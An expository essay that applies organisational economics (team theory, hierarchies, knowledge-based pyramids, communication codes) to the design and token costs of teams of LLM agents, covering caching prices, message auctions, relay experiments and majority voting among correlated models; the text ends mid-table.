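The second arrangement, Radner's, gives the fastest answer, but one processor is busy for all 3 units before it can start on the next batch. In the third, nobody is busy for more than 2 units, so the firm can handle a new batch every 2 units. This looks like an ordinary company, with staff who read raw data and a boss who reads only reports. Bolton and Dewatripont's agents also work faster if they concentrate on one kind of task. The firm gains by dividing the work more finely until the extra reports take more time than the specialisation saves.

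Neither reason for a pyramid applies fully to LLM agents. A model's weights don't change while it works, so an agent doesn't get quicker at reading invoices by reading a thousand of them. It may still benefit from a smaller kind of specialisation, with shorter instructions and fewer tools. Each batch can also go to different agents. Van Zandt notes that Radner's one-batch analysis applies when managers are hourly workers and a different set can take each problem. LLM agents fit that description well, since a developer can start eight new copies for each batch and stop them afterwards.

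Prat (1997), *Hierarchies of processors with endogenous capacity*, offers a better reason for a pyramid of LLM agents. In his model, the firm can buy faster processors at a higher wage. Efficient hierarchies then tend to have equally capable processors within each level, more capable ones higher up, and no skip-level reporting. Developers face much the same choice when they pay more for a stronger model to coordinate cheaper ones.

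Delay does more harm if the facts change while the team is working. Van Zandt considered a firm that keeps reallocating a resource among shops whose costs keep shifting. With 64 shops, a central office working alone bases its allocation on figures 10 periods old. If the firm sets up eight divisions of eight shops, each division can divide its own share using figures only 7 periods old. But this takes 225 operations per round instead of 193, and the centre has to divide the resource among the divisions using figures 14 periods old.

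The best staff size also depends on how fast the environment changes. *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, 2001) models a staff that can average more observations as it grows but takes longer to do so. If managers cost money, the best staff is largest when the environment changes at a moderate rate. When it changes very fast, a large sample would be out of date before anyone used it, and when it hardly changes, a few observations are enough. Signed contracts don't change while agents read them, so this reason for a larger team doesn't apply there. It matters more for agents that watch a market or edit a program that others are also editing.

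### Passing only the hard problems upward

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, knowledge is the scarce resource. Workers meet different kinds of problems, and learning to solve each kind takes effort. Nobody can tell in advance which expert a problem needs, so a worker tries it first and asks for help if stuck.

Suppose a support desk gets five types of case, making up 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% of the total. Each person takes one case a day, a solved case is worth £100, and it costs each person £10 a day to keep up their knowledge of each type. Someone working alone should learn a type only if it brings in more than £10 a day, which is true of the first three. That person solves 90% of cases and earns £60 a day after costs, so 11 people working separately earn £660.

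Now suppose one of the 11 stops taking cases and answers questions from the other ten. Each question takes 40% of the helper's day.

1. The ten workers learn only the two commonest types, at £20 each. They get stuck on a quarter of their cases.
2. That makes 2.5 questions a day, which exactly fills the helper's time.
3. The helper learns all five types for £50. The rarest type would bring a lone worker only £3 a day, but across ten workers it brings £30.
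4. The team solves all ten cases and earns £1,000 − £200 − £50 = £750.

The desk handles one fewer case each day but is still £90 better off. In Garicano's full model, such teams form a pyramid in which people higher up deal with rarer problems.

Workers learn more and ask less when learning gets easier, but they learn less when asking gets easier. In the example, if a question took 20% of the helper's day, the best plan for a team of 11 would be for the workers to learn only the most common type and pass on half their cases. The team would then earn £850.

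Learning can cost almost nothing for LLM agents, because copying a trained model also copies its knowledge. If knowledge were free at the support desk, all 11 people would know all five types and together earn £1,100 a day, so taking one of them off cases to answer questions would lose £100 a day. Garicano's model therefore gives no reason to put identical copies in a hierarchy.

There is still a reason to divide knowledge among agents if using it is expensive. A large model costs more per token than a small one, so it can make sense to let the small one try first. If a long manual isn't in the model's training data, every agent that needs it has to read it, so it can also make sense for one agent to read it and answer questions from ten others.

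Garicano's workers also know when they can't solve a problem. A small model may instead give a wrong answer without passing the problem to the large model. The designer then needs to check the small model's answers, and if checking costs as much as asking the large model directly, using the small model first saves nothing.

### Learning a common shorthand

Specialists talk faster among themselves if they have their own vocabulary, but outsiders can't follow it. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) modelled a firm's language as a set of words, each covering a range of possible problems. A salesperson hears a customer's problem and picks a word, and an engineer then searches that word's range. People can learn only a limited number of words, so the best code uses precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems.

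Garicano and Prat set out the simplest version, in which problems lie between 0 and 1 and the code has two words. If all problems are equally likely, each word should cover half the range. If the likelihood rises steadily from zero at one end, the first word should cover the 61% of the range where problems are rarer, and the second the 39% where they are more common. This reduces the engineer's average search from 50% of the range to 47%.

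That small gain can justify separate codes. A second department might have common problems that lie at the other end of the range. With a common code, either department can take a customer when the other is too busy, but both have to search half the range every time. If searching the whole range costs 1.5 times the value of solving a problem, which is fairly high, the common code is better only if each department has more than about a one-in-three chance of getting two customers at once, and the same chance of getting none. A firm can also hire a translator who knows both codes, which is a different reason for having a manager. A translator works best when search costs are moderate.

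LLM agents already share a very large vocabulary, so they start with the common code that the firm in Crémer and his colleagues' model has to give something up to get. The limit on learning words matters again when a developer wants a code shorter than ordinary language, because every agent that uses the abbreviations usually needs their definitions in its context. A code for twenty standard error types might save more tokens than its definitions take up if the agents send a thousand messages, but not if they send ten.

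### How ability changes the number of managers

In John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom's (1991) model, managers have limited time to study the units below them. Each manager receives a share of a resource from above and divides it among subordinates whose costs are uncertain. More managers can study more, but each must be paid a wage.

Geanakoplos and Milgrom found that the best number of managers first rises and then falls with their ability. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose complete ignorance about costs would lose a firm £40 a day, and *M* managers of ability *a* reduce this to £40/(1 + *aM*). Each manager costs £1. The best number is then roughly √(40/*a*) − 1/*a*:

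| Ability of each manager | Best number of managers |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |

Managers who learn almost nothing aren't worth their wages. Somewhat useful managers are worth hiring in large numbers, but when managers are very able, a few can find out nearly everything worth knowing. If the same holds for LLM agents, better models may call for smaller teams, and a team size that suited last year's model may no longer be right. But the formula relies on each manager adding independent information. Copies of one model that read the same page tend to make the same mistakes, so the tenth copy adds less than the formula implies.

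An agent's finite context resembles the managers' limited time. Van Zandt gives an example in which each manager can read only three figures besides the allocation from above. Ten managers can still allocate a resource perfectly among 21 shops, provided each one receives an accurate total for every group below. He notes that it is too optimistic to assume these totals are simply available. In a team of agents, somebody has to write the summaries, and any error in them spreads to the decisions above. His example also shows why limiting what each member can process need not limit the team's size. In Geanakoplos and Milgrom's model, no firm is too large unless the designer restricts the shape of the hierarchy or the information available, because one firm can always make another its subsidiary and usefully shift some resources between them.

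### Whom to listen to

A team may do best to listen closely to a few members and ignore the rest, even when all its members are identical. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2013) considers a team in which each member adapts one task to news that only that member sees, and the other tasks then have to fit the change. The team can communicate only a limited amount before it acts.

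Two engineers are designing a machine, one the motor and the other the casing. Each learns something that calls for changing their own part. The typical change called for has size 1, and the engineer makes a fraction *k* of it. Failing to adapt fully causes a loss of (1 − *k*)². The other engineer doesn't know a share *u* of the variance in this news, and the resulting mismatch adds a loss of 9*k*²*u*. The best choice is *k* = 1/(1 + 9*u*), which leaves a total loss of 9*u*/(1 + 9*u*) for that part.

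Each bit of communication about a part cuts *u* to a quarter of what it was. The engineers can divide their bits equally or spend them all on one part:

| Total communication | Loss if divided equally | Loss if all about one part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| 4 bits | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 6 bits | 0.25 | 0.90 |

With 2 bits, the engineers should talk about only one part, such as the motor. The motor's designer can then make 64% of the change needed in light of the news, while the casing's designer makes 10% and otherwise keeps to the original plan. If they divided their time equally, each would make 31%. With 4 bits or more, they should listen to each other equally.

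Dessein and colleagues show that this pattern holds for larger teams. The best network divides all attention equally among a limited number of leaders, and that number falls as attention becomes scarcer. This is because attention and initiative reinforce each other. Members can safely depart from the plan only if others pay attention to them, and paying attention to someone who always keeps to the plan is pointless. When attention is scarce, the team should do the tasks that affect others more strongly as planned, and pay attention to the members doing other tasks.

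Better communication technology can also make the best organisation smaller. When communication is poor, a large firm that mostly follows a fixed plan gains from sharing its overheads. As communication improves, firms benefit from responding to more of their members' news, which is easier in a small firm because it has fewer tasks to coordinate. Firms with intermediate technology may therefore do best to shrink.

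An LLM agent can take in far more than 2 bits. Its context window can hold everything that a dozen colleagues write, so capacity alone is rarely a reason to ignore most of them. But the agent may not make good use of everything in the window, in which case its attention is still scarce, however large the window is. The advice would then be to let one or two agents make changes that others must follow, and to fix the rest in advance. In a software project, for example, the developer could freeze the format in which most modules exchange data and let only the database agent propose changes to it.

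### Which tasks belong together

In Jacques Crémer's model of grouping (1980), a division sees conditions in its own units before it decides what they should send one another, but it has to settle its dealings with other divisions in advance. Crémer showed that the best grouping minimises the variance of the transfers between divisions.

The variance of shipments between units matters here, not their volume. Suppose a mill sends a bread kitchen exactly 500 kg of flour every day, while a dairy sends a pastry kitchen between 0 and 60 kg of butter, depending on that morning's costs. The dairy and the pastry kitchen belong in the same division. The mill and the bread kitchen can be in different divisions, because a standing order is enough to handle the flour.

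This result carries over to LLM agents more directly than most. An agent can use anything in its own context, but it needs a message to get anything from another agent's. The context window limits how much can go in one "division". A developer dividing a program should therefore give one agent the two modules whose interface is still changing, even if they exchange little data. Modules with a settled interface can go to different agents, however much data passes between them. But the developer, or a coordinator that divides the task before anyone has read the material, has to guess which parts will interact unpredictably.

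Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos (2006) treated the number of tasks per worker as a choice too. In their model, as Garicano and Prat explain, workers should have broader jobs if local conditions vary a lot and responding to them is important, because workers can coordinate their own tasks without messages. Firms limit how broad jobs are because workers lose specialised skill. A general-purpose model loses less skill when it switches tasks, which favours fewer agents with broader jobs until their contexts fill up.

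### What full information adds in a large team

Kenneth Arrow and Roy Radner's *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (1979) examined how much full information adds when a team has many members. To see why size matters, suppose each shop in a chain knows how much flour it needs today. The amounts vary independently around a known average, with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Head office has ordered the average amount for every shop, and each shop takes what it needs. Any shortage or surplus for the whole chain costs £1 per kg.

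High and low needs partly cancel out. With *n* shops and normally distributed needs, the chain misses its total by about 8√*n* kg on average, or £8/√*n* per shop. Full information can't save more than that, so it is worth at most £4 a shop in a chain of four and 80p in a chain of 100. If each shop's report costs £1, complete reporting can't pay for itself in a chain of more than 64 shops.

The cancelling depends on the shops' needs being independent. If the needs of any two shops have a correlation of 0.25, the miss per shop never falls below £4, however many shops there are, because a busy day for one is often a busy day for all. Agents that share a model have the same problem because they share its mistakes. The cancelling also requires the team's payoff to be a sum over its members. This is true of a hundred agents sorting separate batches of invoices, where an error in one batch does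 little harm to the total. If the agents are looking for the one clause that makes a contract void, a single missing report can make the team's answer wrong, and adding more agents doesn't average the error away.

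## What a token budget charges for

In the examples so far, a message had a fixed cost, such as £3 for a text between the restaurant partners or £1 for a shop's report to head office. The cost of a message between LLM agents depends on how long it is, how many agents read it and how often, and what else the team could have done with the same tokens.

### Writing once, reading many times

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each time an agent acts, the program running it sends the model the whole conversation again, as Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains in a worked example. Anthropic charges for both input and output tokens, so the developer pays for an old message again every time an agent acts with that message in its context.

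Suppose *n* agents discuss a task for *R* rounds. In each round, every agent reads everything that all of them wrote in earlier rounds and then writes *L* tokens. Together they write *nRL* tokens. In round *r*, each agent reads *nL*(*r* − 1) tokens, so all of them read *n*²*L*(*r* − 1). Adding up the rounds gives

tokens read = *n*²*L* × *R*(*R* − 1)/2

With 500-token messages and three rounds, five agents write 7,500 tokens and read 37,500. Ten agents write twice as much but read four times as much.

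The amount of reading grows more slowly if the agents write only to a coordinator. In the simplest version, each worker reports once and the coordinator writes the answer. In a longer version, the workers report three times, and after each round the coordinator sends them all the same 500-token reply.

| Arrangement | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, all reading each other, 3 rounds | 7,500 | 37,500 |
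| 10 agents, all reading each other, 3 rounds | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 5 workers and a coordinator, 1 report each | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 workers and a coordinator, 1 report each | 5,500 | 5,000 |
| 5 workers and a coordinator, 3 rounds | 9,000 | 31,500 |
| 10 workers and a coordinator, 3 rounds | 16,500 | 61,500 |

With five workers and three rounds, using a coordinator saves few tokens compared with having all agents read each other's messages. Having each worker report only once saves far more, because no agent has earlier messages to reread. The choice of network matters more with ten agents, since doubling the team doubles the reading with a coordinator but quadruples it when all agents read each other's messages. These figures are for messages of a fixed length, but real agents choose how much to write, and in some tests cutting links has raised total token use.

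Every request also includes the task prompt, meaning the instructions and any shared documents. If the prompt is 4,000 tokens, ten agents in three rounds read it 30 times, which adds 120,000 tokens to the 150,000 above. When the ten workers report once, they and the coordinator read 44,000 tokens of prompt and 5,000 tokens of reports, so the prompt makes up about 90% of the reading. A developer can avoid most of this repetition only if each agent needs just part of the material. If ten agents all read a 40,000-token file, they read 400,000 tokens in total, but if each reads a different tenth, they read 40,000.

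Measurements also show that agents read more tokens than they write. *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, cites one comparison of agent teams in which agents read two to three tokens for each one they wrote. It also cites Bai and colleagues, who ran eight models on 500 programming tasks and found a ratio above 150 to 1. The survey separates the tokens agents use on their own work from those they use to communicate. According to the survey, specialisation reduces the tokens used for work as a team grows, but the tokens used for communication can grow with the square of the number of agents. The cheapest team that reaches a given quality is the one with the smallest total of the two. As the support desk example showed, though, copies of one model gain less from specialising than people do.

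### What cached input changes

Agents that reread the same text make the model repeat the same computation. Providers can store the results and reuse them for any later request that begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed these prices per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 in early December 2026: $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input that the system also stores for five minutes, $0.20 for input reused from storage, and $40 for output.

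Take the ten agents that read each other for three rounds, with the 4,000-token prompt. They write 15,000 tokens and read 270,000, but the prompt and the messages that they read come to only 14,000 different tokens. How much caching saves depends on whether the agents can share one stored copy:

| | No caching | Each agent reuses only its own history | All agents share one history |
|---|---|---|---|
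| Writing | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Reading | $2.16 | $1.43 | $0.19 |
| Total | $2.76 | $2.03 | $0.79 |

Agents can share a stored history only if their requests are identical from the first word to the end of the shared part. If a developer starts each request with a different role, such as "You are the security reviewer" or "You are the tester", the agents can't share anything. The role has to come after the common prompt and transcript. The agents also can't all start at once. The stored copy becomes available only when the first response begins, so if there are ten agents, nine have to wait briefly for the other one. Waiting saves money but gives up some of the time gained by working in parallel.

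Without caching, reading a message five times costs as much as writing it, but when agents share a cached history, it takes 200 readings. At that price, the number of agents that receive a message hardly matters, and the developer should worry mainly about how much they write. The discount varies by provider. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of ordinary input and $1 for cached input, which is a tenth of the ordinary price, while Anthropic's cached price is a fortieth. The same shared conversation would cost $1.18 with OpenAI's model, compared with $3.45 without caching.

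Cached text still takes up room in the context window and can affect the price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists two sets of prices for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. Input costs $0.10 per million tokens for a request of up to 100,000 tokens. For a longer request, all of the input costs $0.50 per million, and cached tokens count toward the length. If a coordinator's context already holds 99,800 tokens, reading them costs about one cent without caching. Adding a 500-token report raises that to five cents, so this report adds hundreds of times as much to the cost as the one before it.

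### Prices and budgets

A developer can control spending with a price or a hard budget. With a price, an agent keeps using tokens as long as they add more value than they cost, which is the net-value rule from team theory. With a hard budget, the agent can use up to a fixed number of tokens, and unused tokens are worth nothing to the team.

Under a token budget, the shadow price of a token is the extra payoff from one more token if the team used it as well as possible. Suppose an agent is checking a contract. Its first 1,000 tokens of thinking raise the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, and the next four blocks of 1,000 add 12, 7, 4 and 2 points. The agent can also ask a colleague one question. Writing and reading the question and reply takes 1,000 tokens in total and adds 5 points.

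| Budget | Best use | Total gain | Gain from 1,000 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Thinking only | 32 points | 7 points |
| 3,000 | Thinking only | 39 points | 5 points |
| 4,000 | 3,000 of thinking and the question | 44 points | 4 points |
| 5,000 | 4,000 of thinking and the question | 48 points | 2 points |
| 6,000 | 5,000 of thinking and the question | 50 points | 0 |

The last column is the shadow price per 1,000 tokens. A developer who deducted 3 points from the agent's score for every 1,000 tokens would get the same result as one who set a budget of 5,000 tokens, since the agent would use tokens wherever they add more than 3 points per 1,000.

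The two methods give different results when tasks differ. Suppose a second contract is so simple that the first 1,000 tokens of thinking settle it. If each contract has a budget of 4,000 tokens, the last 3,000 on the simple one achieve nothing, while 2,000 more on the harder one would add 6 points. At a single price of 1 point per 1,000 tokens, the agent would stop early on the simple contract and continue on the harder one. But under a price, the developer doesn't know the bill in advance. Bai and colleagues found that token use differed by up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task, and that models were poor at predicting their own use.

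The survey defines the shadow price in the same way, but its formula adds the purchase price of a token, the cost of waiting for other agents and the cost of agreeing on formats. That sum is the full cost of a token, not its shadow price, which depends on how much one more token would improve the result.

Budgets also differ in what they count. Anthropic lets developers set a token budget for a Claude model's whole task, covering its thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text. The model receives a running count of the tokens left and paces its work to fit, but it may exceed the budget. In Anthropic's example, an agent's program sends about 20,800 tokens of input over three requests, and the model generates 15,000. The budget falls by only 19,000 because it counts each piece of text once, even if the program sends it again.

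If the ten agents had budgets of this kind and received each other's messages as tool results, each would use 1,500 tokens on writing and 9,000 on the other agents' messages. Counting each message once excludes rereading, but the team's total still grows roughly with the square of its size.

### A message displaces thinking

In the bakery, a report cost *c*, which came out of the profits but didn't make either manager worse at deciding how much to bake. A message between LLM agents can make them worse at deciding, because messages and reasoning use the same token budget.

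Current models usually reason in text before they answer. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that this thinking is priced as output, like the visible reply. In one of its examples, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens are thinking. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise says that hidden reasoning is billed and takes up room in the context window. Under Anthropic's task budgets, a model thinks less as its budget runs down, so an agent that has just read a long message from another agent has less budget left for thinking.

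To include this in the theory, let Ω(η, *T*) be the best expected payoff with information structure η and *T* tokens for thinking. If a message uses *k* tokens to write and read and changes the information structure to η′, a team with a budget of *B* should send it only if

Ω(η′, *B* − *k*) > Ω(η, *B*)

The message then displaces thinking worth Ω(η′, *B*) − Ω(η′, *B* − *k*). In the contract example, the question has the same length and is worth 5 points whatever the budget. With 3,000 tokens, it would displace thinking worth 7 points, so the agent shouldn't ask. With 4,000, it would displace thinking worth only 4, so the agent should ask. The value of the displaced thinking depends on the budget, which is also why a fair comparison between a team and a single agent gives both the same number of tokens.

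Some of the economists' models come close to this. When one of Radner's processors reads a subtotal, it uses a unit of time that it could have used to read an original number. But his model has no trade-off between adding more carefully and reporting more fully, because every sum is exact.

A message can also save thinking. If one agent uses 3,000 tokens to work out that two invoices are duplicates, it can tell nine colleagues in 50 tokens and spare each of them the same work. On a tight budget, the best messages may therefore be short statements of conclusions that took many tokens to reach, provided that the readers trust them enough not to repeat the work.

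Thinking can displace messages too. Anthropic also lets developers set a hard limit on the output of each request, covering thinking and reply together. A limit that suits a short reply is often too small once the model starts to think, and the model may reach it before finishing its report. The team is still charged for the thinking, but the other agents never receive the result. A developer can avoid this by limiting messages separately, as in TeamGym's test of message budgets, so that a message displaces only other messages.

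### Bidding for the right to speak

To apply the net-value rule, somebody has to estimate what each message is worth. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, tried to have a team learn these estimates. In their system, DALA, agents bid in an auction for the right to speak. Each round works as follows:

1. Every agent drafts a message.
2. A small neural network, separate from the language model, predicts how well the team will do if everyone receives that draft.
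3. The system compares the prediction with the average for that round's drafts, measures the difference in standard deviations and divides it by the length of the draft. The result is the agent's bid. If it is zero or less, the agent stays silent.
4. The auctioneer picks the set of drafts with the highest total bid that fits within the round's token limit.
5. Each winner pays for the harm it does to the others, meaning the bids that would have won if it had been absent.

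The size of the bid also determines the form of the message. High bidders send their full text, medium bidders send a summary, and low bidders send only keywords.

Suppose three agents have drafts with predicted values of 10, 8 and 3, and the limit is 200 tokens. The first draft is 200 tokens long and the second is 50. The first two agents bid about 0.0051 and 0.0068, and the third stays silent. Only one draft fits, so the second agent wins and pays 0.0051, the bid it displaced. If the limit were 250 tokens, both drafts would fit and neither agent would pay anything. Like a shadow price, the payment is zero when the team has tokens to spare.

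The payments don't involve money. They matter in training, where the system attempts many tasks and each agent's reward is the team's progress minus a multiple of what that agent paid. A reinforcement-learning method then makes choices that earned high rewards more likely. The payment rule comes partly from Groves, who wanted to stop division managers from sending false reports. DALA's agents have little opportunity to send false bids, because a formula computes them.

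The bids rank drafts by value per token, whereas the net-value rule subtracts the cost of the tokens from the value. In the example, the shorter draft is the better choice only if the 150 tokens it saves can later add more than 2 to the payoff. The bids are also relative to the round's average, so below-average drafts go unsent even when every draft is useful, and the best draft can win even when all are nearly useless.

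Fan and colleagues tested DALA with an early version of GPT-4, far weaker than current models. They divided the essential information among the agents so that each had something to report. These are some of their results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
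| One model, simple prompt | 82.1% | 0.15 million | 85.4% | 3.5 million |
| Debate among agents | 83.7% | 1.5 million | 90.2% | 22 million |
| Team with some links removed (AgentPrune-R) | 84.0% | 0.96 million | 95.8% | 7.5 million |
| DALA | 84.3% | 0.38 million | 96.2% | 6.2 million |

Elsewhere the paper says DALA used 0.18 million tokens on MMLU. On either figure, the auction's main advantage over AgentPrune-R was that it used fewer tokens, at least 60% fewer on MMLU and 17% fewer on GSM8K. It was less than half a percentage point more accurate on each test. Compared with a single model, DALA scored about 2 points higher on MMLU and 11 points higher on GSM8K, but it used nearly twice as many tokens on GSM8K.

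The estimates of value were essential. When Fan and colleagues replaced the learned predictions with a simple rule, such as bidding in proportion to length, accuracy on MMLU fell to 75.8%, well below a single model's. Removing the payments from training reduced it to 77.5% and nearly doubled average token use across the two tests. They removed five parts in turn, and each removal left the team less accurate than the single model on MMLU.

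The agents also wrote less when tokens were scarce. With a budget of a million tokens for MMLU, they sent full messages 31% to 49% of the time, depending on the subject, and stayed silent 3% to 6% of the time. With 100,000 tokens, they sent full messages 2% to 7% of the time and stayed silent 33% to 40%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agents learned when to be quiet, but the system also shortens messages and forces silence when the budget is tight, so some of the change would have happened without learning. The 3% is also hard to reconcile with the bidding formula. At least one draft in every round must be at or below the average, which means silence for that agent, so silence could be that rare only in teams of more than 30.

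DALA's budget leaves out much of what a developer pays for. It counts each winning message once, however many agents read it. It doesn't count losing drafts, although an agent has to write a draft before the system can value it, and output tokens are the most expensive kind. When an agent stays silent in DALA, the other agents therefore have less to read, but the silent agent has still written its draft. The auction also compares messages only with one another, so a message can win even if the team would have gained more by using the same tokens to think.

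## When all agents work from the same evidence

If a developer gives five agents the same folder of documents to discuss, no message between them can add a fact, because each agent already has the whole folder. In March 2026, Ao and colleagues published theorems about what such a team can achieve, and an experiment in which chains of agents did far worse than one model alone.

### A ceiling for every network

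In their model, each agent in a network has a decision rule, reads a shared context and sends messages to others, and a final agent acts. Some agents may also receive outside signals, such as the results of a tool. The first theorem rests on three premises:

1. The shared context is the agents' only evidence. None of them searches the web, opens another file or runs a program.
2. If agents choose their words partly at random, the randomness has nothing to do with the right answer.
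3. The alternative to the network is one decision maker who sees the same context, can take in all of it and makes the best possible use of it.

Under these premises, no network can beat the single decision maker, because the single decision maker can imitate the network. Suppose one agent lists the arguments for a loan, another lists those against, and a third decides. A single ideal decision maker can read the application, work out what the first two would have written, and decide as the third would have. It therefore does at least as well as the team, and it can use a better way to decide if there is one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else.

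A developer can check the first premise by looking at what the agents can access. No language model satisfies the third premise, so a real model working alone may perform well below the ceiling.

### A network as a way of compressing evidence

The second theorem adds a limit on how much can reach the final agent. Suppose an insurer's claim file runs to 200 pages and the final agent receives one word: "pay", "refuse" or "investigate". Whether two agents produce that word or twenty debate it first, they sort every possible file into three groups, perhaps with some randomness. One ideal agent that read the file and applied the same rule would do just as well.

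The designer then has to choose the best sorting rule within the limit, and the shape of the network affects the result only through the rule it produces. A good rule groups files that require the same action. With real models the shape may matter more, because some networks may apply the same rule more accurately than others.

### How much a message loses

To measure what compression costs, Ao and colleagues used proper scoring rules, which score probability forecasts in such a way that forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. They proved that the loss from communication equals the average distance between the belief that the full evidence supports and the belief that the message supports. If forecasts are scored by squared error, and *p* and *q* are those two beliefs, the formula is

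loss = E[(*p* − *q*)²]

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's file to judge whether a delivery will be late. Files come in four equally common kinds, for which the chance of a late delivery is 90%, 60%, 40% and 10%. The agent can send a colleague only the word "late" or "on time", and the colleague makes the forecast.

| Belief the file supports | Word sent | Colleague's belief | Squared difference |
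|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | late | 75% | 0.0225 |
| 60% | late | 75% | 0.0225 |
| 40% | on time | 25% | 0.0225 |
| 10% | on time | 25% | 0.0225 |

The best forecasts have an average squared error of 0.165 when made from the file and 0.1875 when made from the word alone, a difference of 0.0225.

Now suppose the colleague writes the wrong word one time in five when passing it to a third agent, who makes the forecast. "Late" then supports a belief of 65%, and the average error rises by another 0.04. The total loss is 0.0625, the sum of the losses at the two steps. Ao and colleagues state this result for the logarithmic score, where the loss is the information about the answer that the message leaves out. In the example, the two steps lose about 0.09 and 0.12 bits, or 0.21 in total. An agent further down the chain can't recover what an earlier one left out unless it can see the file.

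A less precise belief doesn't always lead to a worse decision. If the team only has to say "late" or "on time", the first message doesn't reduce accuracy, because someone with the word would be right 75% of the time, the same as someone with the file. Accuracy falls to 65% only because the second agent makes copying mistakes. Similarly, a chain of agents could keep the first agent's score on a multiple-choice test by passing along only the letter of its answer.

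### The relay experiment

Ao and colleagues then gave 200 multiple-choice questions to one model and to relays, in which each agent writes a message for the next and the last agent answers.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model | 90.7% |
| Relay of two agents | 41.2% |
| Relay of three agents | 43.5% |
| Relay of five agents | 22.5% |

The instructions in the paper's appendix explain much of the fall. The first agent saw the question but was told not to answer it. The later agents, including the one that had to answer, never saw the question and had only the previous agent's text.

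This is a fair test of what a narrow channel can lose, but few developers would build such a channel on purpose. If the last agent had been able to read the question, it could have ignored the notes and done about as well as the single model. The other agents would only have had to copy the first agent's answer if it had been allowed to write it down. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy agents lose by discussing a question they can all read.

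The loss also grew unevenly as the chain got longer. The score fell by almost 50 points at the first handoff, didn't fall at the second, and fell by a total of 21 points over the last two. With 200 questions, the three-agent relay's small lead over the two-agent relay could easily be due to chance.

When the agents in the three-agent relay passed on probabilities for the possible answers, accuracy was 75.2% on a set of 50 questions. The ordinary three-agent relay scored 58.1% on the same questions, so the gain was about 17 points. The 43.5% figure comes from a different set of questions, and comparing against it would overstate the gain as about 32 points. Some of the 17-point gain probably came from relaxing the ban on answering, since a list of probabilities shows which answer the first agent favours.

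Relays with other instructions lose much less. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), agents were told to pass a message on faithfully. With a strong model, losses did not build up from agent to agent, while a weak model's results depended heavily on the format of the message. Errors that entered the weak model's chain were still there three handoffs later in 83% to 100% of cases. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found a handoff loss in all six models it tested, but most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. It disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record. A developer whose agents work in sequence should therefore let each agent open the source documents, even if it also receives notes.

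### Three votes on the same question

A real model can give a wrong answer on one attempt and the right one on the next, with the same text in front of it. Suppose it is right 70% of the time and three copies answer independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

This is consistent with the ceiling theorem. The three copies have no more evidence than one, but the vote filters out some of the mistakes a single copy makes in using it. An ideal reader would make no such mistakes, so it would gain nothing from voting.

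The voters don't need to exchange messages, because each sends its answer to a program that counts the answers. In the terms of team theory, the communication network among the voters is empty.

Voting helps less if the voters make the same mistakes. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model in which all voters give one shared answer on some fraction of occasions and answer independently on the rest. For voters who are each right 70% of the time, their formula gives these results:

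| Voters | Always independent | Shared answer half the time | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 81.1% | 70% |
| Limit for very many | 100% | 85% | 70% |

Copies of one model can have correlated errors even if no copy influences another, because some questions are harder for all of them. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 70%, but a majority vote of three copies raises it to only 73.6%, because voting doesn't help on the harder half. On a question where the model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, three votes lower the chance of a correct result to 35%. More votes make the answer the model gives most often more likely to win, whether or not it is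 correct.

Measured error correlations are often high. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.96 in trading signals from language models. The majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes gives

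9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

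In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting can't identify which one.

### What debate adds to a vote

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and reasons before answering again. Debates usually end in a vote, so a debate that beats a single agent may owe its success to the vote. To separate the two, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, counted the votes of five agents before any discussion and compared the result with the outcome after several rounds. These are average accuracies over seven tests, for two small models from 2024:

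| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
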